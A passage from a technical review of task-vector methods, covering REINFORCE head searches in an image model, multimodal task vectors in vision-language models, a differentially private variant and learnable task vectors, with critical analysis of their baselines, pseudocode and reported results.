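In this example, two heads have logits of 0, so each switch is on half the time and all four masks are equally likely. The losses below are invented, and the last two columns show the loss multiplied by $b_i - 0.5$.

| Means inserted | Loss | Term for head 1 | Term for head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Head 1 only | 1.8 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| Head 2 only | 1.9 | −0.95 | +0.95 |
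| Both | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average (the gradient) | 1.55 | −0.20 | −0.175 |

Both gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises both logits. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.2 and 0.175, the probabilities rise to 0.550 and 0.544, and the expected loss falls from 1.55 to 1.48.

Testing the heads one at a time would show that head 1 lowers the loss by only 0.2 and head 2 by only 0.1. The REINFORCE gradient also reflects each head's effect when the other is on. Head 1 lowers the loss by 0.2 without head 2 and by 1.4 with it, which averages 0.8. Multiplying this average by $\sigma(\theta_1)(1-\sigma(\theta_1)) = 0.25$ gives the 0.20 in the table. In general, each logit moves according to its head's average effect across the sampled settings of all the other heads.

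The samples are noisy, however. The last mask in the table is by far the best, yet on its own it would push both logits down because its terms are positive. Every loss here is positive, so each sample pushes the probabilities away from its own mask, with a smaller push for good masks. Only the average over samples points in the right direction. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the mean loss of 1.55, from each loss. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, in this example, reduces the standard deviation of head 1's terms from 0.81 to 0.23. Hojel and colleagues mention no baseline and rely on many samples.

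### Settings and cost

All logits start at −1, so each switch is initially on 27% of the time. At each of 600 steps, Hojel and colleagues draw 32 masks for each of ten training images, run the model 320 times, and update the logits using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1. They check performance on held-out images every 50 steps and keep the best checkpoint. They then sample the final set of positions from the learned distribution.

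That comes to 192,000 runs for one task, about as many as Todd and colleagues needed to score every head in GPT-J on all 18 of their tasks.

The starting value also limits which combinations the search can find. Any two given switches are both on in about 23 of the first 320 masks (7%). Any five given switches are all on in only 0.14%, which is less than one mask per step. The search can readily find pairs, but it would be hard for it to find a group of five heads that had no effect unless all five were present.

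Hojel and colleagues also ran a multi-task version that learns one set of positions for all the tasks. The inserted means still differ by task, as they do in function vectors. This version uses two images from each of the four tasks and two from a fifth task, which copies the input.

### Results on four image tasks

The original model's prompt includes one example, while every other method in the table gets only the query and the inserted means. Higher is better for segmentation, and lower is better for the other three columns, which give mean squared error.

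| Method | Segmentation (mIoU) | Low light | Colorization | In-painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one example | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Causal mediation, per task | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Causal mediation, multi-task | 0.150 | 1.400 | 1.130 | 1.225 |
| Greedy search, per task | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
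| Greedy search, multi-task | 0.323 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
| REINFORCE, per task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| REINFORCE, multi-task | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |

REINFORCE beats causal mediation by a wide margin on every task, but that baseline is weak. It takes the top 25% of activations, ranked by their effects on just ten images, whereas Todd and colleagues kept only about 2% of heads and ranked them on far more prompts. Replacing a quarter of the activations could easily erase information about the query, and Hojel and colleagues report no results for smaller shares. The baseline also needed far fewer runs, about 11,500 if it scored the same 1,152 groups, which is a seventeenth of what REINFORCE used.

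Greedy random search is a more informative comparison because it also tests sets of heads. It keeps the 17 layers with the highest total variance-ratio scores, tries 100 random masks in which each switch is on with probability 0.3, and starts from the best mask. It then goes through the layers, flipping one switch at a time and keeping the most helpful flip in each layer. On segmentation, it closes about three quarters of the gap between causal mediation and REINFORCE. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from evaluating heads together, and REINFORCE adds a smaller improvement.

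The variance-ratio score helps the greedy search by narrowing down the layers, even though it is a poor guide to individual positions. When layers were chosen at random instead, segmentation fell from 0.320 to 0.090, although colorization barely changed (0.568 compared with 0.555).

The inserted means score better than a worked example, but the comparison favours them. On segmentation, the average improvement is only 0.015, with no difference on two of the four splits and a lead of 0.03 on the other two. The gains are larger on the other tasks, and the low-light error falls by a third. However, the search minimizes the same squared error that the evaluation reports, an advantage the original model lacks. Cautious, averaged colours tend to lower this error, and Hojel and colleagues suspected that this was why some of their outputs were muted or blurry. The search also uses ten labelled images,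 while the original model gets one example.

Adding the example back to the prompt alongside the inserted means improved in-painting from 0.480 to 0.454 and made the other three tasks slightly worse. For those tasks, the means apparently already supplied what the example would have provided.

Other methods now score higher than visual task vectors at segmenting images. *PromptHub* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also uses MAE-VQGAN, lists the task vectors at 0.38, 0.37, 0.33 and 0.32 on the four splits, an average of 0.350. Prompt-SelF, which needs no training and retrieves an example similar to the query, reaches 0.358. PromptHub trains a module to merge 16 retrieved examples into one and reaches 0.478, though it learns from the full training set rather than the ten images used for the task vectors.

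### Decoder layers and groups of tokens

Hojel and colleagues repeated the segmentation search using only encoder positions or only decoder positions. Averaged over the four splits, the encoder alone gave an mIoU of 0.125 and the decoder alone gave 0.310. The figures they list for both together average 0.325, but these match the multi-task run, and the per-task run in the main results averaged 0.353. They conclude that the model needs interventions in both parts. That is a stronger claim than their results support, because the decoder alone comes fairly close with only a quarter of the model's layers.

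They also varied how many tokens each switch controls. These are the per-task results:

| One switch controls | Segmentation (mIoU) | Low light | Colorization | In-painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in one head | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| One group of tokens in one head | 0.338 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.480 |
| All tokens in one head | 0.245 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

Switching whole heads clearly performs worst, and does worse than the original model on all four tasks. This is probably because replacing a head's output discards the information it carried about the particular picture. Switching by token group can replace a head's output at the blank cell without changing it at the query's patches, but switching the whole head overwrites both. Methods for language models mostly avoid this problem by intervening only at the last token.

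The size of the search space may matter as well. In the greedy search, switching entire layers did better than switching entire heads, which Hojel and colleagues found counterintuitive. They suggest that with 32 switches instead of 512, the search is less likely to get stuck.

Single tokens and groups of tokens perform about equally well overall. Hojel and colleagues write that groups are better for segmentation and colorization, but their per-task results show the reverse. The main results seem to use whichever option did better on each task, since the colorization score matches the single-token run and the low-light and in-painting scores match the grouped run. With grouped tokens, segmentation only equals the original model's 0.338.

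### A test on Llama 2 7B

Hojel and colleagues also tried the search on a language model, Llama 2 7B, and compared the resulting accuracies with those Todd and colleagues had reported for function vectors.

| Method | Landmark → country | Present → past | Country → capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.047 |
| Two examples | 0.868 | 0.950 | 0.920 |
| Ten examples | 0.880 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
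| No examples, causal mediation | 0.691 | 0.880 | 0.825 |
| No examples, REINFORCE | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.952 |

The search roughly matches prompting with ten worked examples on all three tasks, while using 92.5% less computation per query. It scores 0.10 to 0.17 higher than causal mediation. The results are impressive for a method designed for images, but three tasks are very few, and all three are easy enough that two examples give the model most of the benefit of ten.

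The gap is also hard to attribute to joint search, because the two methods differ in other ways. Function vectors use one set of heads for all tasks and are inserted at a single layer (layer 11 in this model), while the REINFORCE search can choose different heads for each task and replaces each head's output in its original place. Pham and colleagues found that both changes help even when heads are scored one at a time. The function-vector accuracies also exclude queries that the model gets wrong with ten examples, but that should favour function vectors, so it can't explain the gap. A fair test of joint search would choose heads by AIE separately for each task, insert their means the way the REINFORCE search does, and compare both methods on the same queries.

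## Multimodal task vectors: separating what is stored from where it is inserted

In June 2024, Huang and colleagues adapted the REINFORCE search for vision-language models so that a model could learn from far more pictures than fit in its prompt. They called the result multimodal task vectors (MTV).

### Two sets of examples

MTV uses one set of examples to compute the stored values and a second set to choose the heads. For a question-answering dataset, Huang and colleagues build 100 prompts, each with four random examples (picture, question and answer) and a further question without its answer. They run the model once on each prompt, record every head's output at the last token before the output projection, and average each head's outputs across the prompts. The averages therefore draw on 400 examples, although each prompt contains only four.

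The second set has 100 examples in exactly the same format as the test, so they are bare questions if the test uses bare questions. The method searches for heads where inserting the means makes the known answers more likely. At test time, the means replace the outputs of those heads, and each query takes about as much compute as a query without examples.

The second set is used because a four-example prompt and a bare question put the model in different states, so a head whose mean helps in one may do harm in the other. Matching the test format also allows the test prompt to contain its own examples. Hojel and colleagues had already made much the same separation, though Huang and colleagues present it as new. Hojel and colleagues took their means from prompts with an example and then searched for positions using queries without one.

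### MTV-EXTRACT, line by line

The search algorithm, MTV-EXTRACT, runs as follows:

1. Give every head a logit $\theta$ with a random starting value.
2. Take one example from the second set, with query $Q_s$ and answer $R_s$.
3. Draw a head mask, switching each head on with probability $\sigma(\theta)$.
4. Run the model on $Q_s$, with the means replacing the outputs of the heads that are on.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the first token of $R_s$, which is low when the model gives that token a high probability.
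6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are 32 masks, update the logits with Adam, and move on to the next example.
7. After the last example, draw one more mask from the learned probabilities and keep it.

Using 100 examples takes 100 updates and 3,200 runs of the model, a sixtieth of the runs Hojel and colleagues used for one image task.

The update in step 6 can't work as printed. It takes the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\theta$, but $\theta$ affects the loss only through the random draw of the mask. Once the mask is fixed, a small change in $\theta$ doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and the logits would stay at their random starting values. REINFORCE multiplies each loss by the gradient of the mask's log-probability. Hojel and colleagues' formula includes this factor, but step 6 omits it.

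The printed version also has a confusing sign. It defines the loss as the *negative* cross-entropy, which the search should increase, but Adam normally minimizes its objective. Both problems appear in Huang and colleagues' first version and in the later one. They are presumably notation errors, and the experiments presumably used the full estimator, but anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally would get a random set of heads.

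The search's loss covers only the first token of the answer, which is enough when the answer is a single letter but ignores most of a longer phrase. The search also draws its final mask at random, so a head with a learned probability of 0.9 is still left out one time in ten. If 100 heads ended the search at 0.5, two final draws would disagree on about 50 of them. Hojel and colleagues also sample their final positions, but they first pick the best checkpoint on held-out images, which MTV-EXTRACT does not do. Ma and colleagues report that repeated runs of MTV choose different heads.

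### Results on four models

Huang and colleagues tested MTV mainly on two question-answering datasets. VizWiz pairs photos taken by blind people with the questions they asked about them. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Dataset | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | VizWiz | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
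| Idefics2 | VizWiz | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| ViLA-1.5 | VizWiz | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| MANTIS | VizWiz | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-VL | OK-VQA | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2 | OK-VQA | 52.4 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| ViLA-1.5 | OK-VQA | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| MANTIS | OK-VQA | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

MTV improves VizWiz scores by a large margin in every model except Qwen-VL. On OK-VQA, only ViLA gains much, and the other three models score within a point of their best result without MTV.

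Eight examples are also not the most that fit. Qwen-VL reaches 46.9% on VizWiz with 16 examples in the prompt and 49.8% with 25, the limit on a 48 GB graphics card. So ordinary prompting with 25 examples beats the headline MTV result, which used 500. MTV improves as well, though, when the prompts behind the means get longer:

| Examples per prompt | Ordinary prompting | MTV, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
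| 4 | 41.3 | 45.2 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 50.4 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| 25 | 49.8 | 56.4 |

The first two rows average five random seeds, so they differ slightly from the main results. At equal prompt length, MTV is 4 to 7.5 points ahead. Longer prompts seem to help more than extra prompts. With 800 total examples, 100 prompts of eight examples gave 50.4%, while 200 prompts of four gave 48.3%. At 25 examples per prompt, doubling the number of prompts lowered accuracy to 51.4%.

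The choice of examples mattered even more. When Huang and colleagues replaced the random examples with a representative selection, MTV's score on VizWiz rose from 45.6% to 58.1%. They made the selection with an algorithm designed to keep every part of the dataset close to a chosen example.

### Weak baselines and a muddled one

Huang and colleagues also ran the two earlier head-based methods on Qwen-VL. Function vectors scored 36.4% on VizWiz and visual task vectors 37.0%, barely above the 35.2% that the model gets with no examples. The researchers take this as evidence for computing the means and choosing the heads in separate steps, but the baselines are too weak to support that conclusion.

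Huang and colleagues inserted the function vector at layer 20 without searching for a better layer. They cite Todd and colleagues for this choice, but Todd and colleagues used layer 11 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and saw the effect drop sharply about two thirds of the way through the network. Qwen-VL's language model also has 32 layers, so layer 20 is close to where one would expect a function vector to stop working. Ma and colleagues later list function vectors at 40.5% on VizWiz with the same model, but at only 52.8% on OK-VQA, which is below the score they list with no examples.

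The visual-task-vector baseline was run with one-example prompts, ten runs to compute the means and ten iterations to choose the heads, whereas Hojel and colleagues had used 600 steps. Since MTV is otherwise nearly the same algorithm, much of the difference between 37.0% and 45.6% could come from MTV's larger budget.

Fine-tuning on the same number of VizWiz examples did better than MTV on VizWiz, with 62.0%, but the fine-tuned model then scored only 25.1% on OK-VQA. Huang and colleagues' first version specifies that the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small matrices that add to the model's weights. The size of the loss on OK-VQA is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about which model was fine-tuned. The results list it under Qwen-VL, which starts at 58.6% on OK-VQA, for a drop of 33.5 points, while the accompanying text says it was ViLA, which starts at 32.8%, for a drop of 7.7.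 The comparison also favors MTV, whose 62.0% on OK-VQA matches the main result for a vector built from OK-VQA examples. LoRA's matrices can also be switched off for other tasks, just as a task vector can.

### Borrowed heads

Because the head set is separate, heads chosen for one dataset can be tested on another. Huang and colleagues took the heads that MTV-EXTRACT had chosen for ViLA on VizWiz and used them on OK-VQA, recomputing only the mean activations. Accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 32.8% with no examples, 36.5% with eight examples and 40.6% with heads chosen on OK-VQA. The VizWiz heads therefore gave 5.5 of the 7.8 points that MTV gained over no examples with heads chosen on OK-VQA.

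They repeated the test on two image-classification datasets, one of flowers and one of birds. Each prompt shows a picture from each of two species and asks which species a third picture belongs to. With one set of examples in the prompt, ViLA scored 88.4% on birds. Adding mean attention-head outputs from bird examples raised the score to 89.9% when the heads were chosen using flowers, and to 89.7% when they were chosen using birds.

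If this holds up, one search could serve a family of similar tasks, and a new task would need only forward passes to compute its means. But neither test includes a random set of heads of the same size, so it is hard to say whether the search found heads that suit visual question answering in general or many different sets would have done about as well.

### Text-only tasks

MTV works without pictures too. Huang and colleagues tried two language tasks on LLaMA-3-8B:

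| Task | 10 examples | 400 examples | MTV, 100 prompts of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 65.2% | 68.5% | 76.7% |
| Antonyms | 56.0% | 57.6% | 61.7% |

These two tasks may not be typical. Park and colleagues ran MTV on Llama-3.1-8B across 57 tasks from the function-vector work, where it averaged 73.2%, below the 76.8% that the model reached with ten examples in the prompt. MTV also scored lower than ten-example prompting on all three harder benchmarks they tried, including a test of logical inference (34.7% compared with 44.0%). However, it kept its lead over function vectors, which averaged 33.2% on the 57 tasks.

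### Does the vector compress hundreds of examples?

Huang and colleagues describe the mean activations as a compressed form of many examples. If so, a vector made from very few examples should do clearly worse. They tested the extreme case on ViLA by taking the activations from a single run on one four-example prompt, without averaging.

| ViLA | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28.0 | 32.8 |
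| 4 examples in the prompt | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| MTV from one 4-example prompt | 57.4 | 40.0 |
| MTV from 400 examples | 55.2 | 40.6 |

Using a hundredth of the examples did not reduce accuracy on VizWiz and reduced it by 0.6 points on OK-VQA. The single-prompt vector also beat four-example prompting by 18 points on VizWiz. Activations from a prompt can't contain more information about its examples than the prompt does, so the extra accuracy must come from something other than extra information about the examples.

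The choice of heads is the obvious candidate explanation. The search used 100 separate labelled examples (presumably in this test as well) and optimized directly for the right answers, which is a form of training even though the model's weights stay fixed. The 400-example comparison on LLaMA-3 fits this explanation, because a compressed copy of 400 examples should at best match the originals, and MTV beat them by 4 to 8 points. The MANTIS results on VizWiz fit it too. Four examples in the prompt cut accuracy from 36.3% to 26.4%, so a faithful summary of such prompts should also have lowered it, but activations from similar prompts raised it to 51.0%.

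Overwriting a head removes its original output, so part of the large gain from choosing heads may come from disabling heads that mislead the model. In VizWiz, the correct reply is "unanswerable" when the picture doesn't contain the answer. The search scores only the first token, so it could easily find heads that simply make this reply more likely. Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately would show how much of the gain comes from this.

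The stored values still matter in some settings. Qwen-VL rose from 45.2% to 56.4% as the extraction prompts grew, and better examples helped it by a similar amount. But those comparisons presumably involved a new head search each time, so they don't isolate the effect of the values. When Huang and colleagues replaced one of the four examples in every prompt with one from the wrong dataset, MTV lost only 2.2 points of its 10.4-point gain on VizWiz. Park and colleagues, who choose heads by gradient descent, found that means from one ten-example prompt did nearly as well as means from 50 (89.7% compared with 90.0%).

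### A differentially private version

Means computed from medical scans or tax forms could leak information about them. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, modified MTV to limit this. Their standard is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $O$,

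$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$, here 0.00001.

They privatize the means first. They split 900 training examples into 100 chunks of nine, so that each example affects only one run of the model. They then scale down the vector of all head outputs in each layer where necessary, so that its length is at most 1. Finally, they average over the chunks and add Gaussian noise. They need to add noise only once, because later queries use the noisy means and not the examples.

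The amount of noise depends on how far one example can move the average. Ngong and colleagues put this at $\sqrt{32} \times 1/100 \approx 0.057$ for 32 layers. That looks too small by a factor of two, because changing an example could reverse the direction of a chunk's activations, which moves them by twice their length. With the larger bound, the same noise would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 instead of 1.

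The head mask can also leak information. In one variant, Ngong and colleagues run the search on public data from a similar task, with no privacy loss. In the other, they run it on the private data, draw candidate masks from the learned probabilities, keep the 12 most frequent, and add noise to their scores before picking one. The privacy guarantee for this second variant is doubtful because they prove it for the final pick while taking the 12 candidates as given, although these also come from the private data.

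At a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1, the public-data variant scored 50.4% on VizWiz with Qwen-VL, compared with 54.6% for ordinary MTV and about 35% with no examples. Privacy thus lowered the score by 4.2 points, or roughly a fifth of MTV's gain. This difference is uncertain because the scores are averages over three seeds, and a separate check, apparently with the same settings, gives 49.1% with a spread of 10.3 points. The same check lists the private-data variant at 77.2%, which is far above every other result for this model on VizWiz and probably an error.

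The noise is also much larger than the means. With the stated settings, the noise added to each stored number has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A layer of Qwen-VL has 4,096 such numbers, so the layer's noise vector has a length of about 13.5, while the mean it is added to has a length of at most 1. Using 1,000 chunks instead of 50 makes the noise 20 times smaller, yet accuracy was 48.7% with 1,000 chunks and 49.8% with 50. Ngong and colleagues interpret this as robustness to the number of chunks. But if the experiments followed the stated settings, MTV kept most of its gain on VizWiz with stored values that were mostly noise, which again suggests that much of the gain comes from the choice of heads. Inserting zeros at the same heads would be a simple test of this.

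On flowers, the private version scored 96.2%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary MTV. Ngong and colleagues attribute this to a weak baseline, and suggest more generally that clipping and noise may limit extreme activations.

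## Learnable task vectors: a trained weight for every head

A head mask includes each head's mean activation at full strength or not at all. In February 2025, Saglam and colleagues replaced the binary mask with real-valued weights. Their Learnable Task Vector (LTV) uses every head in the model, and gradient descent sets how much each one contributes. Because the loss varies smoothly with these weights, ordinary backpropagation can train them without REINFORCE or sampled masks.

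*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* also uses the abbreviation LTV, but for "Learned Task Vectors", whose values are trained directly rather than computed from head outputs.

### One vector per layer

For task $t$, the vector for layer $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the mean activations of that layer's own heads, taken after the output projection:

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

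Suppose a layer has two heads with mean activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), and the learned weights are 0.5 and −1. The layer's vector is then (0.5, −3, 0), whereas an unweighted sum would be (1, 3, 3).

The experimenter adds $v^t_\ell$ to the residual stream after every layer $\ell$, so each layer after the first works on a stream that the earlier vectors have changed. A function vector, by contrast, is one sum added at one layer.

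Each head has one trained weight, which makes 96 weights in the small GPT-2 that Saglam and colleagues use for regression (12 layers of 8 heads) and 448 in GPT-J. The weights have no bounds and can be negative, but the vectors are still tightly constrained because training can only reweight what the heads already write to the residual stream. In GPT-J, each layer's vector is a combination of 16 fixed directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

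Saglam and colleagues give two reasons for keeping each sum within its layer. The stream at layer $\ell$ already contains the outputs of earlier heads, so adding them again would be redundant. Outputs from later heads would give a layer information it does not normally receive. Including every head in every layer's sum, each with a separate weight, would also require 12,544 weights in GPT-J.

An LTV adds to the heads' outputs without replacing them. In GPT-J, a layer's heads and its MLP receive the same input, so adding $v^t_\ell$ after the layer has the same effect as changing each head's output from $a_{\ell j}(p)$ to $a_{\ell j}(p) + \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. A weight of zero leaves a head's output unchanged, and a weight of one adds the head's mean to its output.

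### Training on prompts that hide the task

For language tasks, Saglam and colleagues train the weights on prompts with shuffled answers, the same corruption that Todd and colleagues use to score heads. GPT-J could often answer from intact examples alone, so shuffling the answers means that any improvement has to come from the inserted vectors.

Each training step begins with 100 intact prompts of five examples. The experimenters average every head's output over them, build the layer vectors from the current weights, and insert these into a batch of shuffled prompts. They then adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss

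$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \tilde{M}\big(y_i \mid \tilde{p}_i;\, v^t_\Phi\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of all the weights and $\tilde{M}$ is the probability that the model, with the vectors inserted, gives to the correct answer $y_i$. The model's own parameters stay frozen. Each task gets its own set of weights.

Training the weights uses 10,000 samples per task and about 120,000 steps. The paper gives the batch size as 256 in the main text and 32 in an appendix, so each task's weights were trained on between about 4 million and 31 million prompts. Function vectors use no gradient training, and Todd and colleagues scored GPT-J's heads with only 450 shuffled prompts.

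### Results on 15 language tasks

Saglam and colleagues tested GPT-J on 15 tasks, with no examples and with five. The table gives percent accuracy for some of these tasks and the average over all 15.

| Task | No examples | With FV | With LTV | Five shuffled examples | With FV | With LTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2.3 | 35.2 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| English → French | 0.0 | 23.4 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
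| Product → company | 0.0 | 29.3 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 62.5 | 74.2 |
| Synonyms | 1.2 | 2.7 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 40.6 |
| Sentiment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 74.6 | 69.5 | 94.5 |
| Place name in a sentence | 6.6 | 37.9 | 27.3 | 23.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 |
| Average of 15 tasks | 3.2 | 24.5 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 53.3 | 65.6 |

The other baselines were Hendel and colleagues' task vector, a refined version of it called the state vector, and in-context vectors, which use the main direction in which hidden states differ. The LTV had the highest score in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The function vector scored more than ten points higher in the remaining one, which tested picking the place name out of a sentence when the prompt contained no examples.

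Saglam and colleagues label the second condition simply "few-shot", but they describe shuffling the example answers for the language tasks. The scores support this. On picking out an organization's name from a sentence, GPT-J alone scores 21.9% with no examples and 16.8% with five. Correct examples would be unlikely to lower the score, whereas shuffled ones pair each sentence with an organization that usually isn't in it. The few-shot results therefore measure recovery from misleading examples. The paper has no scores for GPT-J with five *correct* examples, so it doesn't show how close the LTV comes to ordinary in-context learning.

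By the paper's count, the LTV is statistically ahead of every other method in 19 of the 30 comparisons. This count uses a generous rule, which requires only that the LTV's average lie above each rival's 95% interval and ignores the uncertainty in the LTV's own score. For antonyms with no examples, the LTV scored 53.5 ± 6.2 and in-context vectors scored 46.4 ± 5.6. Combining the two margins in the usual way for independent samples gives $\sqrt{6.2^2 + 5.6^2} \approx 8.4$ points, which is more than the gap of 7.1. Applying this test to all 30 comparisons leaves 14 clear wins. That is still a strong result, and the LTV came first in 29 of the 30 comparisons, which chance can't plausibly explain.

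It is much less clear that the learned weights explain the LTV's performance. The LTV differs from the function vector in using all the heads, inserting a vector at every layer, and having weights trained for each task, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences. In-context vectors also differ by layer but have no trained head weights, and they average 31.1% with no examples, against 24.5% for function vectors. Saglam and colleagues attribute the strong performance of in-context vectors to this variation across layers. Setting all 448 weights to one and keeping everything else the same would have shown how much the training adds.

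The comparison also needs a baseline that gets the same training, such as a vector whose values are trained directly. Fu and colleagues greatly improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy by training a function vector this way, and *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that directly trained vectors are more accurate than extracted ones. If such a vector beat the LTV on the same data, it would mean that restricting the LTV to combinations of head outputs lowers its accuracy.

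A smaller worry is overlap between training and test data. The paper mentions no separate set of test pairs for the language tasks. The antonym dataset has 2,398 word pairs, so each one served as a training query more than a thousand times on average. The 448 weights leave little room to memorize thousands of answers, but they could learn which answers are common, which would help most on tasks with few possible answers.

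### Blocking in-context learning in regression

Saglam and colleagues also wanted a test without words. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) had trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to learn mathematical functions from examples. For each prompt, they drew a random vector $w$ of 20 numbers and listed inputs with their outputs ($x_1,\ w^\top x_1,\ x_2,\ w^\top x_2, \ldots$). The prompt ended with a new input, whose output the model had to predict. Since $w$ was new each time, the model could learn it only from the examples.

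Twenty noiseless examples are enough to determine $w$ exactly. The model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1.

Saglam and colleagues use these linear functions, sparse linear functions with only 3 of 20 coefficients non-zero, and small neural networks with 100 hidden units. They argue that shuffling the answers wouldn't work here because no linear function fits a shuffled prompt. The prompt would contradict what the model learned in training and confuse it, when the aim is only to hide the function.

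The experiments block in-context learning by using prompts longer than any in training, where the models' errors rise. These models add a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the prompt. The linear models have room for 101 examples but trained on at most 41, and the models for neural-network functions have room for 201 but trained on at most 101. The vectors for later positions never received a gradient, so they still hold their random starting values. If a query follows 60 examples in a linear model, the heads have not learned to use its position vector. Heads can also use position to match each output with the input just before it.

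For theoretical support, Saglam and colleagues cite a theorem from Wibisono and Wang (2024), *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, that covers a different situation. It concerns sequences of the form *a b c a*, in which a model must predict the last symbol from the first three. A one-layer model without position information can identify *c* as the third symbol, but it treats *a* and *b* as an unordered pair, so it cannot determine which to repeat. In Wibisono and Wang's experiment with 20 symbols, such a model was right 30% of the time, compared with 100% for models with position vectors.

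However, accuracy was 89% with five layers and no position vectors. Wibisono and Wang also prove that two layers are enough in principle to tell the two orders apart, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Garg and colleagues' model has 12 layers, and its late position vectors are random rather than missing. So the theorem doesn't establish that in-context learning must fail in that model, and the only evidence for blocking is that the errors go up.

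Blocking also depends on the kind of function. Saglam and colleagues left out decision trees, which Garg and colleagues had studied, because untrained positions hardly affect trees. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to trees' discrete rules. But a model learning a tree must also match each output to its input, so untrained positions can't always prevent this matching.

### The regression results

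For regression, training minimizes the squared error on the query in prompts of a fixed length $T_v$, longer than any that the model saw in its own training:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tilde{M}(p^f \mid v^f_\Phi) - f(x_{\text{query}})\big)^2\Big]$$

Training the weights on prompts of 42 examples, just past the limit, made little difference. Training on prompts of 56 examples for linear functions, or 126 for neural networks, was enough to keep the error close to the unmodified model's error at its normal training length, for prompts of up to 101 or 201 examples. Training on longer prompts helped little more.

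Function vectors helped somewhat in linear regression, but in-context vectors increased the error. Saglam and colleagues did try to strengthen these baselines. For the function vector, they used 35 of the 96 heads instead of ten, inserted the vector at three layers, and included dummy examples in the prompt.

The LTV also performed well when the test data changed. With noise added to the outputs, the function vector got considerably worse, while the LTV needed training prompts of about 71 examples to do as well as it had with 56 before the noise. With inputs drawn from a skewed distribution, in which a few directions account for most of the variation, the LTV's errors fluctuated more but stayed low on average.

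These results are good, but they don't show that the vector encodes the function. Unlike a shuffled prompt, an over-long one still contains correct examples. The first 41 are at familiar positions, and the model processes them exactly as it did in training because a token can't attend to later ones. Those examples are enough to determine $w$ twice over, so the vector may only need to help the model use them from an unfamiliar position. It can't be doing this by cancelling one position's random values, because weights trained at 56 examples also work at 101. But it could be supplying something that all the trained positions share and the untrained ones lack. Hendel and colleagues' conflict test would help, because a vector from one function would have to encode that function to override a prompt full of examples of another.

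The aims changed between versions. In a 2024 workshop abstract, Saglam and colleagues presented the method as a way to fix poor performance beyond the trained length. In the 2025 paper, they say that length generalization isn't the main purpose, and they use long prompts as a controlled way to switch off in-context learning.

### LTV and LoRA

Training the LTV's 96 numbers on labelled data could be seen as small-scale fine-tuning, so Saglam and colleagues compare it with LoRA, which they apply to four attention matrices in each of the 12 layers. Each matrix needs $2 \times 256 \times 8 = 4{,}096$ trainable numbers, or 196,608 in total, about 2,000 times as many as the LTV. LoRA brought no notable improvement when trained on prompts of the maximum length for the same 2,000 steps. They conclude that the LTV's benefit comes from encoding the task, not from fine-tuning.

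That doesn't follow, because LoRA's failure shows only that this LoRA set-up didn't solve the problem. It may be better evidence about LoRA than about the LTV. Saglam and colleagues attribute the failure to LoRA's reliance on the model's existing position vectors, but the LTV relies on them too. LoRA also changes how the model transforms its input, while the LTV adds vectors directly to the residual stream, which could suit a problem caused by bad added vectors. Better controls would be to train the missing position vectors themselves, or to train a free vector at each layer. The second would need only 3,072 parameters.

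### Does the LTV restore the final hidden state?

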